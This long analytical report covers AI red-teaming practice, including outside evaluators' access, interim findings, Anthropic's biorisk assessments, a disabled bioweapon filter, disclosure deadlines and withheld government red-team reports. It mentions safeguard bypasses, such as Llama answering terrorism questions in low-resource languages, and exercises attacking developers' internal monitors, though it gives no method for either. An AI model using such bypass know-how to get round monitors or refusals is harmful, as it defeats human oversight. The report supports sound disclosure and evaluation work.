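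These rules matter because employees often know where the problems are. An evaluator searching a million training records without guidance could miss something that an engineer would mention in passing. A worried employee is also less likely to speak up if the company has to take part in the conversation.

OpenAI's recent dismissals make that worry more serious. Before it announced the agreements, the company fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, though OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees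 may now hesitate to talk to outside evaluators.

OpenAI says in its defence that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A limited pilot is a sensible way to start something new, provided that the limits loosen, but the early signs are mixed. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to the same report, Transluce didn't consider its access employee-like either.

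### Access without a veto

METR's earlier work with Anthropic gives some idea of what an outside evaluator can achieve. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR needed access to the private report to learn what the public wording left out, and the right to publish to tell anyone else.

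This gave the public a better account of the risk, but it didn't give METR a say in what Anthropic built or released. The main published terms of METR's new arrangement cover what it can see and what it can publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A bank can't dismiss its regulator for writing a critical report. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could tell the public, and the prospect of embarrassment might deter the company, though this works best while people are paying attention. To give its evaluators more power, a developer could promise to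 hold each major release until they have reported, and to explain publicly if it goes ahead against their advice.

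## Publishing findings while the work continues

An interim finding is a result that a team marks as open to revision and publishes while its work continues. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic described what it had learned about national security risks from a year of tests on four model releases. It said its models still fell short of the danger thresholds it had set but were getting closer. Two months later, it released a model under stricter protections.

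Four other kinds of document report similar work, and readers should expect different things from each.

| Document | Timing | Review before publication | Main audience | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim finding | During the work | Usually only colleagues | Researchers and officials | The reasoning, any data included and, later, whether the finding held up |
| System card | With a new model | The developer's own staff | Customers, researchers and regulators | Scores on public tests |
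| Peer-reviewed paper | Often many months after the experiment | Independent specialists | Researchers | Methods and statistics, sometimes the data |
| Security advisory | Usually when a fix is ready | The finder and the supplier | People who run the affected system | Whether they have the flaw and whether the fix works |
| Incident report | After something has gone wrong | The organisation involved, sometimes with outside investigators | Those affected and the public | The account, against their own records |

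A document's format doesn't always show whether its findings are final. AI researchers often post papers online before a journal or conference has reviewed them, so a paper can look finished before anyone outside the team has checked it. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model family, and every three to six months it issues a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether it should continue developing them. These are formal documents, but in the August 2026 report the company changed a rating it had given in February, as a team might revise an interim finding.

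### How the outlets publish and correct

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has a blog, which Anthropic says was inspired by the informal research updates of its Alignment Science and Interpretability teams. The team published six articles there between June and November 2025. A year later, its page on Anthropic's main site listed 38 posts. Some of the latest cover cryptography and proving that software is secure, so the team now publishes work on defences alongside its tests of models.

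The blog as a whole is informal, and individual posts vary in how clearly they mark results as provisional. Anthropic mostly revises its findings in new publications. It repeated the robot-dog experiment with a newer model, wrote a second report on the office shop, and changed its explanation of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents within two months.

UK AISI's red team published 13 posts between February 2025 and September 2026. They were unevenly spaced, with three in about two weeks around the start of September 2025 and none between late April and late July 2026. The team described a July 2026 post on attacking AI companies' internal monitors as "early learnings", and one from April as an update on its methods. In other posts, it announced completed papers or the results of a single evaluation. None of the titles mentions a correction, though the team does return to some subjects, such as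 how it tests models for misalignment (behaviour that goes against what their developers or users want).

METR labels its provisional work most clearly, keeping its notes apart from its main research under the heading "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". It published 20 of these notes between August 2025 and November 2026. Some revisit earlier work. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa answered misreadings of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long the tasks take humans. Two months later, Alexander Barry examined how much the estimates depend on modelling choices. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a revised assessment of part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, the reviewers tried to indicate where their conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

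Microsoft's red team has released white papers and software. In a 2025 paper on testing 100 products, the team looked back over more than three years of operations, and the company publishes further updates on the programme in its transparency reports. Outsiders can run PyRIT, the team's attack software, on their own systems, which lets them examine a method even if they can't check Microsoft's results.

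OpenAI has tended to publish posts on red-teaming alongside a release or after a period of work. When it described its work with the US and UK institutes in September 2025, it had already fixed the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so that part of the post resembled a security advisory. Outside groups have sometimes published the follow-up. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a pair of openly available models, along with what OpenAI did in response.

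When a correction appears as a new post, someone who finds the old post through a search may never see the correction. Anthropic's March 2025 post has no note that the company tightened its protections two months later.

### Anthropic on biological risk, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has made public statements about biological risk since July 2023, so its early statements can now be compared with what followed. After its 150-hour project with biosecurity experts, Anthropic thought that a model without protections could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone would. It believed the effect was probably small but growing fast, partly because larger models seemed more capable. It warned that the risks might become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more", which meant between July 2025 and July 2026.

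The company briefed governments and other developers on the details but considered them too sensitive to publish, so the public had a dated forecast and almost none of the evidence behind it.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude now beat its human expert baseline at planning how to clone DNA, but was still worse than experts at interpreting scientific figures. Even the best plan in Anthropic's small planning studies would have failed. Anthropic nonetheless expected its models to need the stricter ASL-3 protections soon.

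In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. Its policy requires the higher level of protection if a model has reached the capability threshold, or if the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests cleared the model. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing them before it had a model that required them.

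Outsiders had little information for judging the decision. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests that developers reported in their most recent model cards. The most common were publicly described benchmarks, and models had quickly reached the top scores on them. The scores were hard to interpret because a written test leaves out much of what happens in a laboratory. For most of the other tests, they found the methods and results often very opaque. They accepted that developers might be withholding dangerous information, but Epoch AI, the research organisation that published their analysis, doubted that this was the full explanation.

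Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gave some more evidence that September. In a new trial of written plans, people who used Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. The post also disclosed a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic procedures. Claude made no observable difference, and everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took the participants' performance as a sign that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested.

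That suggestion looks weaker now. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, apparently the trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. Only nine of that trial's 153 participants completed its core tasks. The tasks were harder than those in the pilot, so the two results don't conflict, but someone who read only about the pilot could easily have overestimated what novices can do in a laboratory.

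### Stronger models and a gap in the safeguards

Anthropic's assessment had changed by June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. On its launch page, Anthropic described the biology skills of this class of model as a substantial risk. In the models' system card, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. At launch, the system blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model.

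Some of Anthropic's earlier assurances about its safeguards turned out to be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the bioweapon filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking or recording flagged messages. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that vetted them could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

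To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people sent during those 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

These numbers let a reader follow the company's reasoning, which its earlier biology posts usually didn't. They don't show how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and staff who read only flagged conversations would not have seen those. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But it also thought the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about, and it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

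Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. That conclusion would be harder to defend under the old wording. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version covers only replacing experts and leaves out other ways a model could help.

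A report on misuse followed in September, covering eight months of activity that Anthropic had disrupted (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that five cases involved working scientists whose research could have supported weapons development. Anthropic banned their accounts but said it could not assert that they intended harm. These cases are better evidence than a written test that people seek this kind of help, but they can't show whether anyone would have built a weapon.

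### How well the 2023 forecast held up

Anthropic's own evidence supports the forecast's timing. The company adopted stricter protections as a precaution 22 months after the forecast, and at just under three years it reported that a model could give significant uplift.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what Anthropic meant by risks being "actualized", which could be that models acquired the ability or that somebody used it to cause harm. There is good reason to think the first has happened, at least for some users, but the cases published so far don't establish the second. The forecast was also about models without mitigations, while the models available to the public had protections that grew stricter over the same period. Anthropic made the forecast, ran most of the tests, set the thresholds and then changed one of them.

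The later statements also concern different people. In May 2025, Anthropic worried that Opus 4 could help people with basic scientific training. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, it has since said that Opus 4 was not capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. Both statements could be true, since an expert may gain nothing from advice that is new to a beginner. But anyone scoring the series has to decide which kind of user each statement is about, and Anthropic hasn't published a test repeated in the same form on both groups from 2023 to 2026.

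### The case for publishing early

Findings about AI models go out of date quickly. The paper by Hong and colleagues came out six months after their trial ended, and a team that waits for a journal might be describing a model that few people still use.

The obvious drawback of publishing early is that nobody independent has checked the work. An outside review can be reasonably quick, though. Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August 2026, and METR published reviews of two of its sections 67 and 83 days later. A developer could publish its findings at once, say that a review is under way, and attach the review when it arrives. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not biology, which SecureBio reviewed on more restrictive terms.

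Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by one of the company's own models, Mythos 5, which spent 24 minutes comparing the draft section on misalignment with internal documents and messages. Its review described the section as largely faithful but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. This kind of review is a useful extra check, but a company that uses its own model to review its work still needs an outside reviewer.

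Early publication also lets other people prepare. Anthropic said it disclosed the missing filters partly so that other developers would look for the same gap in their own systems. Such a warning would be much less useful a year later.

However, a warning based on a very small sample may lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. Suppose Anthropic had split its eight-person pilot into two groups of four, and four of the eight people had succeeded at a task. By chance alone, all four successes would fall in the same group about 3 per cent of the time (2 of 70 possible combinations). That split would be statistically significant by the usual standard, but any less extreme split would not. In the actual pilot, nearly everyone did well, so Claude had almost no room to help and the study could not have detected a benefit. Anthropic did warn readers that the experiment was very small and the procedures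 basic.

Publishing forecasts early also lets people check them. If Anthropic had kept its 2023 forecast private, it could have claimed in 2026 to have been right all along.

A team that chooses which findings to publish can make its results look better than they are, even if every number is correct. If it ran ten small studies of a model that gave no benefit, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, it would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one positive result (1 − 0.95^10), and publishing only that one would mislead readers. Anthropic ran its laboratory pilot in 2024 but left it out of its March 2025 post, which reported the more encouraging results for Claude in written planning. The null result came out that September, at least eight months after the pilot. There is no sign that the company meant to hide it, but if the company had published a list of the studies it had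 started, readers would have known to expect a result.

Companies also gain publicity from their findings, since a post about a model's dangerous capabilities also advertises how capable the model is. In the March 2025 post, Anthropic said that its red team's work "helps us move faster, not slower", which is an argument for the company as much as for the research. The August 2026 Risk Report is some evidence that publicity isn't the only motive, since a company interested only in good publicity probably wouldn't have volunteered that its filters had been off for 11 months. According to The Next Web, most of the coverage still led with the change in the misalignment rating.

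Independent organisations also want people to share their view of AI. METR (2025) described how it handled this when its study found that experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The result seemed to conflict with METR's earlier finding that AI agents were improving fast. METR had stronger evidence that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and it considered making that the headline. It decided that this would understate the slowdown it had measured, so it put the slowdown in the title of the main graph and added as much context as would fit.

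When METR published its work on time horizons, many readers mistook a trend in software tasks that a computer can score for a trend in all tasks. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post. Many people see only the summary or a graph, so the caveat has to appear in those too.

Because of these objections, a team should decide before it starts which results it will publish, and then publish them however they turn out. The objections don't justify keeping results private until they are final.

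### What a usable interim report should state

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. Participants agreed that there were no best practices for red-teaming. The centre's advice was to treat a result as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". For a reader to make use of such a snapshot, the report has to state the conditions:

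- **Model version.** Include the test dates and any changes during the study. A result for an early preview may not apply to the released model.
- **Access.** Say which safeguards were on, and whether testers could see filter scores, written reasoning or the model's internal workings.
- **Hours.** Separate skilled work from time spent learning the system or waiting for software to run. Without a figure for skilled hours, a reader can't tell how hard a flaw was to find.
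- **Number of attempts.** Give the successes and the total, and say how many people or automated runs produced them. Three successes in five attempts and three in 50,000 call for different responses.
- **Baseline.** Compare the result with people who have only the internet, an older model, or the same model without its safeguards.
- **Failures.** Report faults in the test itself, such as a broken tool, a participant who dropped out or an automated grader that gave wrong scores.
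- **Negative results.** Include the attacks that didn't work and the studies that found no effect.

CSET's proposals overlap with this list. It suggested that tests of safeguards always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. It also proposed using edit distance to measure how much testers had to change a prompt to get past the safeguards on different versions of the model. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. This is easy to calculate but could mislead, since a program can rewrite a page in a second while an expert may need a week to find the right three words. The hours and attempts testers needed are probably better measures of difficulty.

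The centre also wanted companies to publish enough for outsiders to assess an exercise, and wanted a body such as NIST to collect best practices. UK AISI had proposed principles for testing safeguards in February 2025, and in June 2025 METR set out its views on what companies should share about the risks of their most advanced models.

Anthropic's biology posts fall well short of the full list.

| Item | July 2023 | March 2025 | September 2025 | August 2026, on filters |
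|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not named | Previews of Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 models; "a version of Claude" in the laboratory | Fable 5 |
| Access | Private interface without monitoring | One preview built to refuse less | Safeguards removed for the planning trial | Anthropic's products |
| Hours | More than 150 | Not stated | Up to two days for each plan | Not stated |
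| Attempts or participants | Not stated | "Small", with no number in the text | Eight in the laboratory; no number in the text for planning | Not stated |
| Baseline | None measured | Internet only | Internet only | The filters at launch |
| Failures and negative results | Expert-level answers infrequent in most areas | Fatal mistakes in the best plan | No uplift in the laboratory | Some harmless requests still blocked |

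Anthropic's posts improved in one important respect after 2023, because the company measured its models against a baseline, but they became less informative about hours worked, which would take one line to report. In short summaries of two exercises on companies' internal monitoring, METR reports that one person spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems and two people spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Assuming full-time weeks, that is about 120 and 240 hours of work, which readers can use to judge the vulnerabilities found.

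Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced that narrower filters had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. This helps the many people who were asking harmless questions about their health. The company checked that the new filter would still "generally" catch harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many it missed before or after the change. Readers need that figure to judge the result, because a filter that caught nothing would have cut the number of requests sent to the weaker model by 100 per cent.

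## What is withheld, and who decides

Anthropic may have had a good reason not to publish how many harmful biology requests its narrower filter missed, since an attacker could use the figure to estimate roughly how many attempts to allow for. The figure may also have looked bad. There are four main reasons for withholding red-team findings, and they differ in who should decide and how long the findings should stay unpublished.

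| Reason | Who should decide | When it should end | What can be public in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard: the details could help someone do harm | Experts in the subject, including some from outside the developer | Possibly never | The conclusion, and the method in general terms |
| Unfixed flaw | The finder and the developer | When a fix reaches users or a deadline passes | That a flaw exists, and when the finder reported it |
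| Classification or contract | The government or the parties to the contract | When they release the material | That the test took place, and who ran it |
| Embarrassment | Nobody with a stake in the result | Immediately | The whole finding |

Outsiders often can't tell which of the four reasons applies, because each leaves the same gap in the published record. UK AISI didn't publish its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and they could have been alarming, reassuring or inconclusive. There is a reasonable case for withholding findings whatever they show. If a tester published every reassuring finding and withheld every alarming one, people would soon infer that any withheld finding was alarming. But the same policy also hides findings that are merely awkward for the developer, and an organisation is unlikely to give embarrassment as its reason.

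Several reasons for withholding a finding can apply at once. For example, a universal jailbreak that testers find a week before a launch is dangerous to describe, has not yet been fixed and would bring bad publicity.

### Coordinated disclosure and fixed deadlines

In conventional security, coordinated disclosure usually goes like this:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw and records which version it affects and how to trigger it.
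2. The finder reports it privately to the supplier, meaning whoever can fix it.
3. The supplier confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and starts work on a fix.
4. The two sides agree when to publish, and the finder may check the fix before its release.
5. The supplier releases the fix, and one or both sides publish an advisory so that users know to install it.

This process suited the two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI could fix them quickly. It works less well when the supplier is slow, because a supplier that controls the publication date has little reason to hurry.

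Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, decided to set the date for publishing those flaws itself. On a policy page it has since updated, the team explains that its researchers had let suppliers choose the date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019).

The team now gives suppliers 90 days to get a fix to users. If they meet that deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that people have time to install it. A supplier that commits to a fix within 14 days of the deadline may get an extension.

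| When the fix reaches users | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 |
| Day 100, as the supplier promised | Day 120 at the latest |
| No fix by day 90, and none due within 14 days | Day 90 |

For flaws that attackers are already using, Google Project Zero cuts the deadline to seven days, with three days' grace.

By July 2025, the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users had a fix, so suppliers had met the deadline for about 95.5 per cent of them. Google had extended the deadline in only 10 cases. The team believes that publishing the few unfixed flaws does little to help attackers, because a typical report covers only one part of a working attack and a fix usually follows soon. It also thinks attackers regularly find the same flaws on their own, so keeping them secret doesn't make users safe.

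In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of early notices. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, explained that a supplier's fix may take a long time to reach people whose devices come from another company. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the supplier's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. It holds back anything it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change and pointed out that Google isn't a neutral bug hunter.

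The trial was still running in November 2026. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, included six flaws left unfixed after their deadlines. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the two oldest were about 20 weeks overdue. This is good evidence that a research team inside a product company can hold its employer to the same rule as everyone else. It helps that the rule leaves little to decide in each case, and that other Google staff don't normally see the team's reports on outside products before publication.

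### Why AI flaws fit this system badly

A fixed deadline works best when one supplier is responsible for the flaw, the supplier's fix clearly works, and the flaw stays fixed. AI flaws often meet none of these conditions.

A jailbreak for one company's model may well work on another's, so the finder has to decide which developers to tell. Suppose five developers share a flaw, and each has a 95.5 per cent chance of fixing it before the publication deadline, the same rate as the vendors Project Zero reported flaws to. If their chances are independent, all five will meet the deadline only about 79 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, publishing on schedule would expose the users of any developer that was late.

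Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, partly because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower fixes. It lists a period of 216 days for one of its ten exceptions, the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which affected processors from several manufacturers.

Fixes for AI models are also often partial. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, someone who makes 20 independent attempts still has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Account bans might stop most people before they made 20 attempts. The developer and the finder could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw is fixed, which makes it hard to say whether the developer has met a deadline.

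A developer that retrains a model for an unrelated purpose may weaken a refusal without noticing, and an attack that a tester published because it no longer worked could then start working again. Openly available models are harder to fix, because the developer can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

When a supplier declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero treats the flaw as an ordinary bug and publishes the details. Publishing a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model would be reckless, even if the developer had a poor reason for not fixing it.

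The early notice would carry over better. A tester could announce which product had a safeguard flaw and when they reported it, without describing the attack. AI models are widely known to have jailbreaks, so this would reveal little, but outsiders could see how long the developer took to respond. At the deadline, the tester could publish a progress report giving the attack's success rate before and after the fix, and keep the method private while it remained dangerous.

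### Classified tests of nuclear knowledge

Governments decide what people may publish about nuclear weapons, so an AI developer can't decide alone which findings on the subject to release. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. The agency then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that permitted sharing. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

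The NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so neither could show the other everything. Anthropic instead used the agency's example prompts to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

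In preliminary testing, the classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts. It made no other errors, and its overall error rate was 3.8 per cent, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations could still get all 80 right by luck.

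Even a low false-alarm rate matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose 10,000 people ask and ten of them want help with a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of those, but a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would also flag about 100 innocent people.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic, flagging people who were only discussing events in the Middle East. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic didn't say how many false alarms or red-team prompts there were, so readers can't judge from the 96 per cent figure how well the classifier works on real users.

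The public therefore knows that the tests took place, how the two sides built the classifier, and how it performed on a few hundred artificial prompts. Anthropic's account omits what the NNSA asked Claude during the year of red-teaming, whether any answer would have helped a weapons programme, and what is on the list of warning signs. Most of this secrecy is justified, since a record of which answers were accurate would be useful to a weapons designer. The NNSA's labels are also easier to trust than a company's, because the agency knows the subject and has no AI model to sell. But readers have to trust Anthropic for the results on real conversations. The obstacle to publishing those is user privacy, and a simple count would not reveal anything classified.

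The partnership was later put in doubt when the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, as O'Brien and Toropin reported for the Associated Press in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology, according to Salem in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Those uses went well beyond testing. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the department's main research centres, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). It was unclear whether testing Claude for dangerous knowledge counted as using it. If classified tests stop early, the public cannot know which questions the testers did not reach.

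### The unpublished government report

In October 2024, red-teamers attacked four companies' AI products at CAMLIS, a machine learning and security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They wrote a report on their findings, but the government never published it, according to an August 2025 story in WIRED.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises WIRED's account of a red-teaming exercise that NIST ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In two days, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to bypass the safeguards of Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

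Two other accounts support the core of the story. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), written partly by members of Humane Intelligence, confirms that the exercise took place and had four model owners. The testers came from the 30 best performers in an earlier NIST pilot, so WIRED's figure of 40 may include other people. The paper calls the results scientifically significant but doesn't give them, and identifies the partner only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant wrote that the report "was never published" and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025, the month Trump took office.

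The reason is much less certain. Several people told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said it had been very difficult to release such studies even under President Biden. One participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment.

Any of the four reasons for withholding could apply. The report described working attacks on commercial products, and the suppliers may not have fixed the flaws or may have had agreements about publication. It could also have embarrassed NIST, because the testers had to assess the agency's own guide to generative AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. WIRED's sources make the political explanation plausible, but no published document confirms it.

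NIST did publish a report on the earlier pilot in November 2025, about a year after the testing. According to the report's abstract (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues), five organisations submitted seven AI applications. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled for the red-teaming. Participants tried to make the applications reveal the plots of television series, ignore people's dietary needs or invent travel information. In 49 of the 267 calibrated judgements that NIST (2025) reports, annotators found that an application had broken its rules.

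The pilot's design shows one way to avoid the problem, although it doesn't replace the report, which still appears to be unpublished. NIST used television spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information, so it could publish the instructions and example scores without helping an attacker. The drawback is that a model that reveals spoilers may still reliably withhold weapons information, because its developer has put far more effort into that.

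Company representatives were at the conference, so the four suppliers probably learned about many of the flaws. Other organisations that used Llama or relied on NIST's guide did not have that chance to learn about them. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing.

### Outside testers and the right of review

A developer can use its contracts with testers to control what they publish. A contract may give the developer the right to correct factual errors, remove particular details, or stop publication. Anthropic keeps the right to stop publication only for evaluators at its lowest level of access.

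Developers have good reasons to want some review of testers' reports. Testers with deep access see customers' data, unreleased products and how safeguards work, and a company that couldn't check their reports would probably show them less. Anthropic gave government testers its list of specific prohibited requests and the criteria it used to judge the answers. Publishing those would help people get round the safeguards. Testers also make mistakes, and the developer's engineers may be the only people who can spot them.

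These reasons justify correcting errors and removing dangerous details, but not vetoing a whole report. Narrower rights can also do damage. If a developer removes the evidence and leaves the conclusion, readers can't judge whether the conclusion is right. A review with no time limit works much like a veto, because the findings soon go out of date. A contract should give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after which the tester can publish with only the agreed categories of information removed.

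People who test without an invitation don't need the developer's approval to publish, but they take a greater legal risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that companies' terms of service, and how they enforce them, discourage good-faith research. A researcher who tries to get past a safeguard may look just like someone who wants to misuse the model, and may fear being sued or losing their account.

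Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow rules for disclosing flaws. They also propose that developers protect these researchers from account suspension, for example by letting universities vouch for them or by offering independent review of appeals.

The obvious objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Having a trusted body vouch for people reduces this risk, but favours those who already belong to an institution. A company's promise to protect researchers also can't bind a prosecutor or another company. Even so, the promise would remove much of the risk for people who want to report what they find, and terms of service are unlikely to deter those who mean harm.

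A later paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), addresses flaws that several developers share. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. Someone who finds a flaw would then not have to guess which companies to contact. But a central collection of working attacks would attract thieves, so it would be safer to circulate a summary and send the dangerous details only to developers that need them to fix the flaw.

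### Making withholding checkable

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states at the start that it is a redacted version. It lists three kinds of material that the internal version covers in more detail: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining.

That is much better than removing things silently. The preliminary analyses are the most worrying category, because an unfinished analysis may be neither dangerous nor confidential, and a company could leave an unwelcome one unfinished indefinitely. A general list at the front also can't explain why a particular passage is missing. Developers and governments could make their decisions easier to check by following a few rules:

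- Announce each exercise before the results are in, so that a missing report is noticeable. The public learned about the CAMLIS report largely because participants talked.
- Mark each cut where it occurs, with its approximate length.
- Give a specific reason for each cut: information hazard, unfixed flaw, classification or contract.
- Name who decided on the cut and which outside organisations have read the full text.
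- Let one of those readers state publicly whether the cuts change the conclusions.
- Set a date for reviewing each cut. For an unfixed flaw this might be 90 days, and for hazardous information a year.
- Publish a cryptographic hash of the full report. This is a short code that a computer calculates from the text, and changing even one character produces a different code. If the organisation releases the report years later, anyone can check that it is the original.

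An organisation could still call an embarrassing finding hazardous, but it would be taking a bigger risk if an outsider had read the full text and was free to disagree in public. For the nuclear tests, that outsider would need a security clearance and should work for neither Anthropic nor the NNSA.

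## Keeping a programme alive in a company that ships products

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o and invited employees to a launch party before safety testing had begun. The company had recently adopted an early version of its Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. Testers fitted the work into one week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal carried that July.

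Release dates are the most obvious threat to a long red-teaming programme. The programme can also decline if its testers are few and junior, can't get enough computing power, leave and take their knowledge with them, or become ill from the material they read.

### Release dates and shorter tests

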